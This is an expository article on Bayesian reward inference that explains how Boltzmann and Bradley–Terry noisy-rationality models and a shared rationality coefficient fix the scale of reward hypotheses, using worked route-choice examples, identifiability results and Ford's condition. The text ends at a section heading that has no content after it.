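# How noisy-rationality models in Bayesian reward inference fix the scale of reward hypotheses

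## Inferring rewards from choices that contain mistakes

Bayesian reward inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating what a person values from their choices. It comes from machine learning, where engineers usually specify a system's aim with a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For most things people care about, nobody knows how to write that rule down. An engineer who wants a navigation system to pick comfortable and safe routes, for example, has no formula for how many potholes equal one dangerous junction. Researchers therefore often record what people choose and look for a reward function that would explain those choices. When the data are demonstrations of behaviour, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a known reward function to behaviour.

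Choices seldom single out one reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a four-state toy world in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same expert behaviour. The paper proposes keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. Each candidate is a reward hypothesis, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that might describe what the person values.

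### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability of each reward hypothesis before any choice comes in. A modeller who knows nothing about the task might spread the prior evenly between a lowest and a highest permitted reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest other shapes where the modeller knows more, for instance a prior concentrated near zero for worlds in which most states hardly matter. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that the person would have made the observed choices if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

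P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

R is a reward hypothesis and D is the set of recorded choices. P(R) is the prior, P(D | R) is the likelihood, and P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. P(D) is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. If the choices are independent given R, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices.

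If the system assumes that people never err, multiplying the probabilities of a person's choices can rule out the true reward hypothesis after a single mistake. Suppose a passenger chooses ten times between a smooth route and a safe one. One hypothesis ranks the smooth route higher every time, and another ranks the safe route higher every time. The passenger cares more about comfort and takes the smooth route nine times, but misreads the map on the tenth trip and takes the safe one. That choice has probability zero under the true hypothesis, so the whole product is zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The first choice already ruled out the other hypothesis. The only hypotheses left are contrived ones that reverse the ranking on the tenth trip alone, or ones that treat all routes as equally good and every choice as a coin toss.

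Suppose instead that the passenger picks the lower-ranked route one time in ten. The record then has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 under the true hypothesis and 0.1⁹ × 0.9 under the rival. The first probability is about 43 million times the second, so the record is still strong evidence for the true hypothesis despite the mistake.

Real data look much more like the second case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers who judged the same pairs of machine-written summaries agreed only about 73% of the time. On a different task, hired labelers agreed at about the same rate, even after screening. Some of the disagreement is presumably a difference of taste, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much comes from taste and how much from error. Either way, a method that allows for no inconsistency would reject every hypothesis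 after a few labels.

### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

A flat error rate of one in ten has an odd consequence. It makes a slip between two nearly identical roads exactly as likely as a slip between a quiet street and a cliff edge. Most work on reward inference uses a different error model, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows. This is the Boltzmann model:

P(c | C, R) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(x)), with the sum running over every option x in C

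C is the set of options available to the person, c is the option they pick, R(c) is the reward of that option under hypothesis R, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality coefficient, β, is a non-negative number that sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as differences in reward grow. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β increases, they become more likely to pick the best option, and in the limit they always do. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the common version of the formula leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

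With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

The probability of choosing A depends on the two rewards only through their difference, R(A) − R(B), which is how much the choice matters according to R. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, equal β times this difference. With β = 1, the person picks the better option about 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5, about 88% when it is 2, and a little over 99% when it is 5.

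The two formulas also apply to feedback other than literal choices between routes. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that almost any kind of feedback can be recast as a choice from a set. Someone who ranks several robot movements picks one ordering out of all possible orderings. Someone with an emergency-stop button picks a moment to press it, or lets the machine run on. When a choice has consequences over time, R(c) must represent the total reward that follows. Ramachandran and Amir use the largest expected total that the person could still collect after taking the action, with later rewards discounted.

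When Ramachandran and Amir write out the posterior, they fold the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula into a single constant, as if it were the same for every reward hypothesis R. In general the sum depends on R, because it adds up exponentials of that hypothesis's own rewards. Leaving it out therefore gives incorrect comparisons between hypotheses with different rewards.

### From taste tests to language models

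Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the two-option formula, in 1929, for rating chess players (Bradley 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 from food tasting. Taste has no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly, so asking which of two samples they prefer is easier than asking for a score. They gave each item i a positive "worth" π(i) and set the probability of choosing i over j to π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

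In one example, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. The second judge liked the first diet best, but the first judge chose it only once in ten tastings and chose each of the other two seven times. The fitted worths for the first judge were 0.0526 for the first diet and 0.4737 for each of the others, which puts the odds at nine to one against the first diet in any pairing. With β = 1, rewards are the logarithms of the worths, so this judge's reward for the second diet exceeds the reward for the first by ln 9, or about 2.2.

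Bradley points out that multiplying all the worths by the same number changes no probability, and removes this freedom by making them sum to one. This multiplication adds the same constant to every worth's logarithm, so it shifts all the rewards equally and leaves their differences, and therefore their scale, unchanged. Scaling the rewards by a factor would mean raising every worth to a power, which does change the probabilities when β is fixed.

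In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied the version for larger sets of options. He required that the relative odds of two options not depend on what else is available. This condition can cause a problem when there are more than two options and some are near-duplicates. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives the example of eleven equally good answers to a question, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model puts about 91% of the probability on those ten, although they are really a single answer.

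Ramachandran and Amir combined the exponential likelihood with a prior over reward functions. They wrote α where most later authors write β, and described it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They tested their method on simulated experts that were deliberately suboptimal. One was a learning program whose learning rate they set so that it came reasonably close to the best policy without reaching it, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Across worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function.

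Ten years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the Bradley–Terry model to neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip they preferred. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and the difference between the two clips' total rewards gave the log-odds of the contractor's choice. Training adjusted the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Judgments on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment were enough to train it. This procedure fits a single reward function instead of computing a full posterior, but it relates reward to choice through the same exponential.

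That link is now used to train most large language models. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls learning from human feedback the predominant method for aligning them. In the standard procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds of the human preference. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. Pitis describes the Boltzmann form as the default model of random choice throughout reinforcement learning, including work that models human behaviour.

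### Why the size of the numbers matters

All of these methods produce numbers, and it is fair to ask how much the numbers mean. The classical answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s studied preferences between lotteries. If a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. As Pitis states in his first axiom, this function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. In plain terms, anyone may replace R by

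R′(x) = a R(x) + b, with a greater than zero

and describe exactly the same preferences. The expected value of any lottery under R′ is a times its expected value under R, plus b, so the lotteries stay in the same order.

Ratios of differences are meaningful within a reward hypothesis, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but they agree on the ratio between any two temperature gaps. Similarly, if B is better than A by 1 and C is better than A by 3, the person should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability one third and A otherwise. Such lotteries only compare differences within a single hypothesis, so they do not connect the unit of one hypothesis to the unit of another.

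The scale of the rewards does not matter to a system that acts on a single hypothesis. Ramachandran and Amir make use of this, remarking that the final rewards can be multiplied by any constant factor without changing the best policy (a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state). A system that is still unsure which hypothesis is true has a harder problem, because it has to combine the rewards from several hypotheses into one decision.

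Their paper also contains the standard result on how to do this. Suppose that the system wants to lose as little as possible, on average over the posterior, compared with what it could have achieved had it known the true rewards. Fix any policy and any starting state. The value of the policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states, where the weight of a state is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, and the reward hypothesis has no effect on them. Averaging the value over hypotheses therefore gives the same weighted sum, applied to averaged rewards. So the best policy under uncertainty is the policy that would be optimal if the true reward function were the posterior mean reward, in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability after the data:

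mean reward of x = Σ P(R | D) × R(x), with the sum running over all hypotheses R

The result is convenient because it replaces a large family of problems with one. It also assumes that a loss of one unit is equally bad under every hypothesis. The proof depends on this assumption but does not justify it.

Two hypotheses about the passenger show how much the scale of a reward hypothesis matters. Option A is the smooth route and option B is the safe one. Under the "comfort" hypothesis, A is better by 1. Under the "safety" hypothesis, B is better by some positive amount s. Given all the data, the two hypotheses are equally probable.

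| | Option A (smooth) | Option B (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under "comfort" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward under "safety" | 0 | s |
| Posterior mean reward | 1/2 | s/2 |

The system picks B exactly when s is greater than 1. At s = 0.9 the passenger gets the smooth route, at s = 1.1 the safe one, and at s = 1 the system is indifferent. Yet s doesn't affect which route either hypothesis ranks higher, so "safety" ranks B above A whether s is 0.001 or 1,000. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's rewards, by contrast, doesn't change the decision. For example, adding 50 to both rewards in the "safety" row raises both posterior means by 25.

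A large enough s can also outweigh a low probability. If "safety" has probability p and "comfort" has probability 1 − p, the system picks B when s is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p at 1%, the system picks B for any s above 99, even though the "safety" hypothesis is almost certainly false.

A system that acted only on the most probable hypothesis would not need to know the relative scale of the others. But Ramachandran and Amir advise against using that hypothesis as an estimate, because the posterior in these problems typically has several separate peaks and the highest one represents it poorly. In the passenger's case, the system would ignore a 49% chance that the passenger cares about safety, however grave the danger.

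Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on resampled versions of the same data, normalized each network's output separately, and then averaged them. Their collection of networks is not a posterior, but averaging them raises the same problem of scale, which the normalization solves by convention. A prior that caps rewards at some maximum also limits how large the scale s can be, but the modeller chooses the cap.

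The passenger's own choices seem a better basis for setting s than either convention. Neither the ranking of the routes nor preferences between lotteries determine s. But the Boltzmann formula uses β to convert reward differences into odds, so s affects how often the passenger should take the safe route.

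## How one shared rationality coefficient gives all hypotheses a common unit

The passenger's choices determine s only once the modeller has settled β. The Boltzmann formula contains β and the rewards only as a product. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k and dividing β by k therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged:

(β / k) × k R(x) = β R(x)

Suppose the passenger takes the safe route on 90% of trips. The odds are nine to one, so β times the reward difference must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 with β = 1, 4.4 with β = 0.5, or 220 with β = 0.01. Recording more trips would make the 90% estimate more precise but would never distinguish between these explanations.

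### The trade-off between β and reward

Researchers in several fields have described this problem. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to recover the payoffs of competitive games from the players' moves. They point out that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, describes the same trade-off between the size of the reward and the size of the noise. The problem also arises without the exponential formula. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), errors follow a normal distribution, and the model learns a separate error size for each language-model answer. Multiplying all the rewards and all the error sizes by the same number still leaves every preference probability unchanged.

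Pitis calls this the "β-reward scale duality", and his derivation of the Boltzmann model shows why theory doesn't remove it. He requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference d between their rewards. Write ψ(d) for those odds. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If there are at least three options and larger differences must also give higher odds, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(β d), where β can be any positive number. With only two options, the requirements allow other functions too. Pitis adds that no axiomatization determines β, and that claims about its right value are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

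He finds the same duality in the training of language models. When engineers adjust a model to produce high-scoring answers, they penalize it for drifting from the original model and multiply that penalty by a coefficient. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds between two answers by the exponential of their score difference divided by the coefficient. If one answer scores 2.2 higher than another and the coefficient is 1, its odds against the other rise ninefold. Doubling both the scores and the coefficient gives the same increase. Only the ratio of the reward scale to the coefficient matters, so tuning the two separately is redundant.

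### What changes when β is fixed

Once the modeller fixes β, R and 2R become rival hypotheses. They rank all the options alike, but 2R predicts fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the predictions for a choice between two options are:

| Reward difference under R | Better option chosen, according to R | Better option chosen, according to 2R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 99% |
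| 4.6 | 99% | 99.99% |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this relation to simulate people who make more mistakes. Halving β has the same effect as halving every reward difference, so a simulated person who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so 75% of the time.

The modeller can also work backwards from choice rates to rewards. If the person picks the better option with probability p, the reward difference is

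R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The common unit is 1/β. If two options differ in reward by one unit, the odds that the person chooses the better one are e to 1, a probability of about 73%, whether the hypothesis is about comfort, safety or anything else.

This gives the scale s a meaning in the passenger's case. The smooth route was better by 1 under "comfort", the safe route was better by s under "safety", and the two hypotheses were equally probable, so the system chose the safe route when s exceeded 1. With β = 1 for both hypotheses, a passenger who cares about comfort takes the smooth route 73% of the time. A passenger who cares about safety takes the safe route 71% of the time if s is 0.9 and 75% of the time if s is 1.1. The system therefore chooses the route favored by the hypothesis that predicts the more consistent passenger.

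All the hypotheses must share one value of β, but the particular value doesn't matter. If a modeller doubles β for every hypothesis and halves all the rewards, the predictions and the decision stay the same.

### How much behaviour reveals about reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which reward functions produce identical behaviour when choices have consequences over time. They assume unlimited observations, a known β and a known environment. For a person who follows the Boltzmann model, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or a combination of the two. Unless the person is indifferent between all the options, multiplying all the rewards by a number other than 1 changes these probabilities, so behaviour reveals the scale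 of the rewards when β is known.

Potential shaping adds bonuses that cancel out over time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state (unrelated to the scale s above), a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. Φ gives each state an arbitrary number. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a certain bridge. The passenger gains 9 on reaching the bridge and loses 10 on leaving it a step later, which discounting reduces to 9. The gain and loss cancel, leaving only a shift that depends on where the trip began. This shift is the same for every route from there, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

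S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a road leads to a traffic light that is equally likely to be green or red. Adding 1,000 to the reward for green and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for red leaves the road's expected reward unchanged. This is harmless as long as the probabilities stay the same, but in a city where the light is green 60% of the time, the same change raises the road's expected reward by 200. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards learned in one environment carry no guarantee in another whose outcome probabilities differ even slightly. The common unit therefore measures differences in expected long-run reward in the environment where the person chose, not the reward of each separate event.

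Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula that shows where the scale comes from. In their model, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, weighted by a number λ. This also produces Boltzmann choices, with λ in the place of 1/β. Every reward function that fits the observed choice probabilities π(a|s) has the form

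f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v gives each state an arbitrary number and E is the average over the possible next states. The choice probabilities enter only through a logarithm multiplied by λ, so λ converts them into reward. The free numbers v do the same job as Φ. With 10 junctions and 3 roads at each, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the three probabilities at each junction add up to one. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each junction.

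Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments removes this freedom, except for a constant added to all the rewards. They contrast this with earlier work that also used several environments but assumed no random variation in choice, and could recover the reward only up to a shift and a change of scale.

A person who never errs reveals much less, because they behave identically under R, 2R and 1,000R. Even unlimited observations of their behaviour can't determine the scale, and may not reveal the full ranking either. If a passenger always takes the smooth route out of three, we can't tell which of the other two they prefer. Skalse and Abate prove that, except when there is a single state with two actions, some reward functions share the same optimal behaviour but rank the remaining policies differently.

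Mistakes can make the data more informative. A perfectly consistent person's choice between two video clips shows only which one they prefer, but if someone who follows the Boltzmann model picks the first clip 90% of the time, that rate also gives the difference in reward, 2.2/β. Skalse and colleagues formalize this contrast for comparisons of behaviour. They caution that it relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on having enough repetitions to know each choice rate exactly.

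Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous error model whose predictions never depend on the scale of rewards must predict the same behaviour for every reward function. Shrinking a reward function steadily towards zero doesn't change such a model's predictions, so by continuity they must match its prediction for the reward function that is zero everywhere. Since every reward function shrinks to that same function, the model must predict the same behaviour for all of them. A model that divides each hypothesis by its range of rewards avoids this result only because its predictions jump at zero.

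### The assumption behind a shared β

The theorems so far take one reward function and one known β. Comparing the scales of different hypotheses requires a further assumption, which is easiest to see by treating the person's mistakes as errors of judgment. Suppose the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option that seems best. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that connects this picture with the Boltzmann model. The person's choices follow that model if the errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve whose spread is proportional to 1/β.

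Using one β for all hypotheses therefore assumes that the person's errors have the same spread, in reward units, whichever hypothesis is true. With β = 1, the passenger's error in judging each route has a standard deviation of about 1.3 units, whether they care about comfort or safety. This assumption can't be tested with data. At most one of the two hypotheses is true of the passenger, so there is only one real error size to observe.

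If the modeller gives each hypothesis its own β, the relative scale becomes arbitrary again. Suppose "comfort" still puts the smooth route ahead by 1 with β = 1, and the two hypotheses are again equally probable after the data. The table gives two descriptions of "safety".

| Description of "safety" | Predicted use of safe route | Posterior mean reward, smooth | Posterior mean reward, safe | System's choice |
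|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route better by 0.5, β = 1 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Smooth |
| Safe route better by 5, β = 0.1 | 62% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Safe |

Both descriptions give every possible record of trips the same probability. If their prior probabilities are also the same, no data can favour one over the other, yet the system chooses differently under each.

Another theorem by Skalse and Abate covers the case where β varies with the reward function in any way, but a learning system assumes it is constant. With unlimited data, the system still recovers the correct ranking of policies, although the rewards may be wrong by a positive factor. Skalse and Abate count this as success because they treat R and 1,000R as equivalent. That is reasonable for a system that will act on a single reward function, but a system that averages several also needs the correct factor.

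The ratio between two coefficients is easier to learn when different people judge by the same rewards. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies experts who share a reward function but have different rationality coefficients. If one expert picks the better of two options 90% of the time and another does so 75% of the time, the first expert's β is twice the second's, because the reward difference is the same for both. The paper proves that a suitable set of comparisons determines the rewards and the coefficients up to a change of zero and scale. Two hypotheses about one passenger don't share a reward difference, so their coefficients can't be compared this way.

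A shared β must also stay the same from one question to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose attention varies, and who may also lean towards familiar formats or concise answers by default. Someone who attends little to a large difference in reward can choose in the same way as someone who attends closely to a small one. Without further restrictions, the same choices then fit a continuous range of combinations of reward, attention and default, and even the reward differences within a single hypothesis no longer have fixed sizes.

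### Common ways to fix the scale

A common convention, and the simplest, is to leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. According to Cao and colleagues, a large family of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly makes the equivalent choice of λ = 1. A modeller who does this for every hypothesis also assumes equal errors, usually without saying so.

Other modellers limit the range of the reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the usual unbounded score for a language model's answer with a finite set of ratings, and the lowest and highest ratings set the scale. The method assigns each answer a probability for every rating, and the preferred answer is the one likely to get the higher rating.

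In a Boltzmann model, limiting the range of rewards caps their scale but doesn't fix it. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the largest possible difference is 1, so no hypothesis can predict that a person will choose the better of two options more than 73% of the time. To allow for a person who does so 99% of the time, the modeller must raise β to at least 4.6 or widen the range. The highest probability a hypothesis can predict again depends only on a product, in this case β times the width of the range.

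*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale with two anchors, which are quality thresholds with fixed numerical values, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The method combines comparisons between answers with judgments of whether a single answer clears each threshold, and it recovers both the rewards and the error sizes. Using it to compare hypotheses about a person's values would require giving the thresholds the same values under every hypothesis, which is also a normalization.

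When the reward is a weighted sum of features, modellers can set its scale by constraining the weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses such a reward in a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation. A neural network first learns a small set of features from demonstrations. The reward of a state s is then w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the state's features and w is their weights. Because only the weights vary, the method can draw 100,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. Its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula with a coefficient β, so doubling w and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged.

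Requiring w to have length 1, meaning that the squares of the weights add up to one, can remove that freedom. Virk and colleagues impose this condition on the payoff weights in their games and estimate the noise level from the players' behaviour. They also need the players to favour some moves over others, because either zero payoffs or pure noise would produce completely even play. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires weights that are never negative and add up to one. Either rule makes the weights and the noise level separately identifiable, given sufficiently varied choices.

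But these rules also set the relative sizes of the hypotheses, which then depend on how the features are measured. Suppose the smooth route scores one point higher for comfort, and the safe route avoids three more accidents per 100,000 trips. The "comfort" hypothesis has weights (1, 0), so it puts the smooth route ahead by 1. A "mixed" hypothesis has weights (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1, and puts the safe route ahead by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If the hypotheses are equally probable, the system takes the safe route.

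If we count accidents per 10,000 trips, the safe route avoids 0.3 more instead of 3. The mixed hypothesis then needs a safety weight ten times as large to describe the same preferences, so its weights become (0.6, 8). Their length is about 8.02, and dividing by it gives about (0.07, 1.00). The safe route's advantage shrinks from 1.8 to 0.22. The "comfort" weights already have length 1 and don't change.

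| Rule for the weights | Unit for accidents | "Mixed" weights | Advantage of safe route under "mixed" | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | per 100,000 trips | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.80 | Safe |
| Sum 1 | per 100,000 trips | (0.43, 0.57) | 1.29 | Safe |
| Length 1 | per 10,000 trips | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.22 | Smooth |

The system now takes the smooth route, although neither the roads nor the passenger's preferences have changed. A modeller can at least argue for a sensible unit when features are hand-made, but the features in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation are learned by a neural network, and nobody chose their units.

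Virk and colleagues study the effect of assuming the wrong length for the weights. In one simulation, the true weights had length 5, and they assumed lengths from a tenth of that to ten times it. The estimated direction of the weights, which gives the relative importance of the features, stayed accurate across this range. By their formula, the estimated noise level is wrong by the same factor as the assumed length. They think the direction is often enough for modelling behaviour, but a weighted average of several hypotheses depends on their lengths as much as their directions.

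A modeller can also require unit length while fixing β. Changing the unit for accidents then changes the predictions as well as the rewards. With β = 1, the mixed hypothesis predicts that the passenger will take the safe route 86% of the time when its advantage is 1.8, and 56% when it is 0.22. If the passenger takes the safe route on nine trips out of ten, the second version fits the record worse and loses probability, although it describes the same preferences.

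## How the likelihood penalizes large stakes, and when it does not

With β fixed, a hypothesis with larger rewards predicts fewer mistakes, so each mistake in the record counts more heavily against it. The size of this penalty follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Take a reward hypothesis under which one option is better than the other by d, and multiply all its rewards by a positive number k. The formula then gives

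P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βkd))

P(worse option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(βkd))

The first probability can't exceed 1, so a choice that agrees with the hypothesis can at most double the hypothesis's likelihood compared with a coin toss, however large k is. The second, the probability of a contrary choice (one for the option the hypothesis ranks lower), keeps shrinking as k grows. It is close to exp(−βkd) when βkd is large, because the 1 in the denominator then hardly matters. With β and d both equal to 1, it is 27% at k = 1, 0.67% at k = 5 and 0.0045% at k = 10.

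The likelihood of a record is the product of such probabilities. When k is large, contrary choices with gaps d₁, d₂, … therefore multiply the likelihood by about exp(−βk(d₁ + d₂ + …)). One choice against a gap of 10 lowers the likelihood by about the same factor as ten choices against a gap of 1.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a similar result for any number of options. If the best option's reward is higher than the chosen one's by d, the probability of the choice is at most exp(−βd). They use this to warn against overestimating β, because a single mistake can then make the true reward function look very improbable. Since β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product, overestimating the scale of the rewards has the same effect.

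### Why very large stakes lose their influence

In the posterior mean, a hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability times its rewards. Multiplying the rewards by k makes it count k times as much, but a contrary choice cuts its probability by a factor of about exp(−βkd). With β = 1 and one contrary choice, its contribution is proportional to

k × exp(−kd)

This product rises until k = 1/d, then falls. With the exact probability instead of the approximation, the peak is at about k = 1.28/d. For d = 1, the exact contribution is 0.28 at the peak, 0.00045 at k = 10 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴² at k = 100.

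The penalty can change the passenger's route. In the earlier calculation, a "safety" hypothesis with a probability of 1% decided the route once s exceeded 99, but the calculation held that probability fixed as s grew. Suppose instead that "comfort" (smooth route better by 1) and "safety" (safe route better by s) start out equally probable, and that the passenger has made one trip, on the smooth route. With β = 1, the trip has probability 0.73 under "comfort" and 1/(1 + exp(s)) under "safety". The smooth route's posterior mean reward is proportional to 0.73, and the safe route's to s/(1 + exp(s)), which is never more than 0.28. So no value of s makes the system take the safe route unless "safety" starts out at least 2.6 times as probable as "comfort".

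The exponential rate of the penalty comes from the logistic shape of the Bradley–Terry formula, and other error models give very different penalties.

### Eight choices out of ten

A longer record lets us see which scale fits best. Suppose the passenger makes ten trips, and on each the safe route is ahead by 1 before any scaling. The passenger takes it eight times. With β = 1, the likelihood of these ten choices, in the order in which they happened, is

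L(k) = [1 / (1 + exp(−k))]⁸ × [1 / (1 + exp(k))]²

The best-fitting k predicts the observed rate of 80%, or odds of four to one, so k = ln 4, or about 1.39. The table also gives the likelihood for a passenger who takes the safe route on all ten trips.

| k | Predicted use of safe route | Likelihood, eight of ten | Likelihood, ten of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0059 | 0.044 |
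| 1.39 | 80% | 0.0067 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0051 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.000042 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000000021 | 0.9995 |

For the passenger who takes the safe route eight times, the likelihood at k = 10 is about 3.3 million times smaller than at the best fit. The rewards at k = 10 are only 7.2 times larger, so k = 10 still contributes about 450,000 times less to the posterior mean than the best fit does.

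The record provides much weaker evidence against small scales. The hypothesis k = 0, that the passenger doesn't care at all, has a likelihood only about seven times lower than that of the best hypothesis. The eight agreeing choices provide little evidence about the lower limit on the stakes, even though they outnumber the two contrary choices that put a firm upper limit on them.

### When every choice agrees

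The last column of the table has no contrary choices, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as k increases, and no finite scale fits best.

When a person always chooses the best option, a hypothesis that scales up the true rewards makes those choices more probable than the true hypothesis does. If the true k is 1, for example, ten correct choices have a likelihood of 0.044 under the true hypothesis, but 0.281 under a hypothesis with rewards twice as large. A proposition by Ghosal and colleagues states that the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate in this case, meaning that no other reward function makes the choices more probable. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the proposition fails if hypotheses can differ in scale.

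Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by setting its log-odds equal to a weighted sum of measurements. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) describes a study in which every infected subject is older than 25 and every uninfected subject is younger. Age minus 25 then predicts infection perfectly, and the larger its weight, the better the fit. The weight can still grow without limit after adding two people aged exactly 25, one infected and one not, because their age minus 25 is zero and the weight has no effect on their predictions.

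The same thing happens in reward inference when some set of feature weights gives every recorded choice at least as much reward as the alternatives. Multiplying those weights by a larger k never makes the recorded choices less probable. Ghosh and colleagues say that separation is not rare and may become more common as analysts use more measurements on samples of modest size. Similarly, adding features to a reward function makes it easier to find weights that no choice contradicts.

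### Ford's condition

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates a result that Ford proved in 1957 for comparisons among several options. The best-fitting rewards are all finite if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group contains an option that the person preferred at least once to an option in the other group. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes an equivalent condition using a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option that it was preferred to at least once. The rewards are finite if every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

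The 1952 pork tasting passed this test by one vote. If the first judge's only vote for the first diet had gone the other way, that diet would have lost every comparison with the other two, and the estimated gap would have been infinite instead of about 2.2.

As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, a researcher can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. It is possible to calculate in advance how likely the data are to pass. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) considers n options whose worths (the exponentials of their rewards when β = 1) differ by at most a factor of κ. If the person judges each compared pair at least L times, the probability that no pair gives a unanimous result is at least

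1 − n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))ᴸ

If the comparisons also link all the options, this is enough to make the estimates finite. For three routes and κ = 4, the guaranteed probability is only 36% with ten comparisons of each pair but exceeds 99% with thirty.

Much larger stakes take far more data to estimate, because the record is less likely to contain the mistakes that would reveal their size. If the safe route is better by 10 and β = 1, the passenger makes a mistake about once in 22,000 trips, so it takes about 15,000 trips to have an even chance of seeing one.

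### What the prior does under separation

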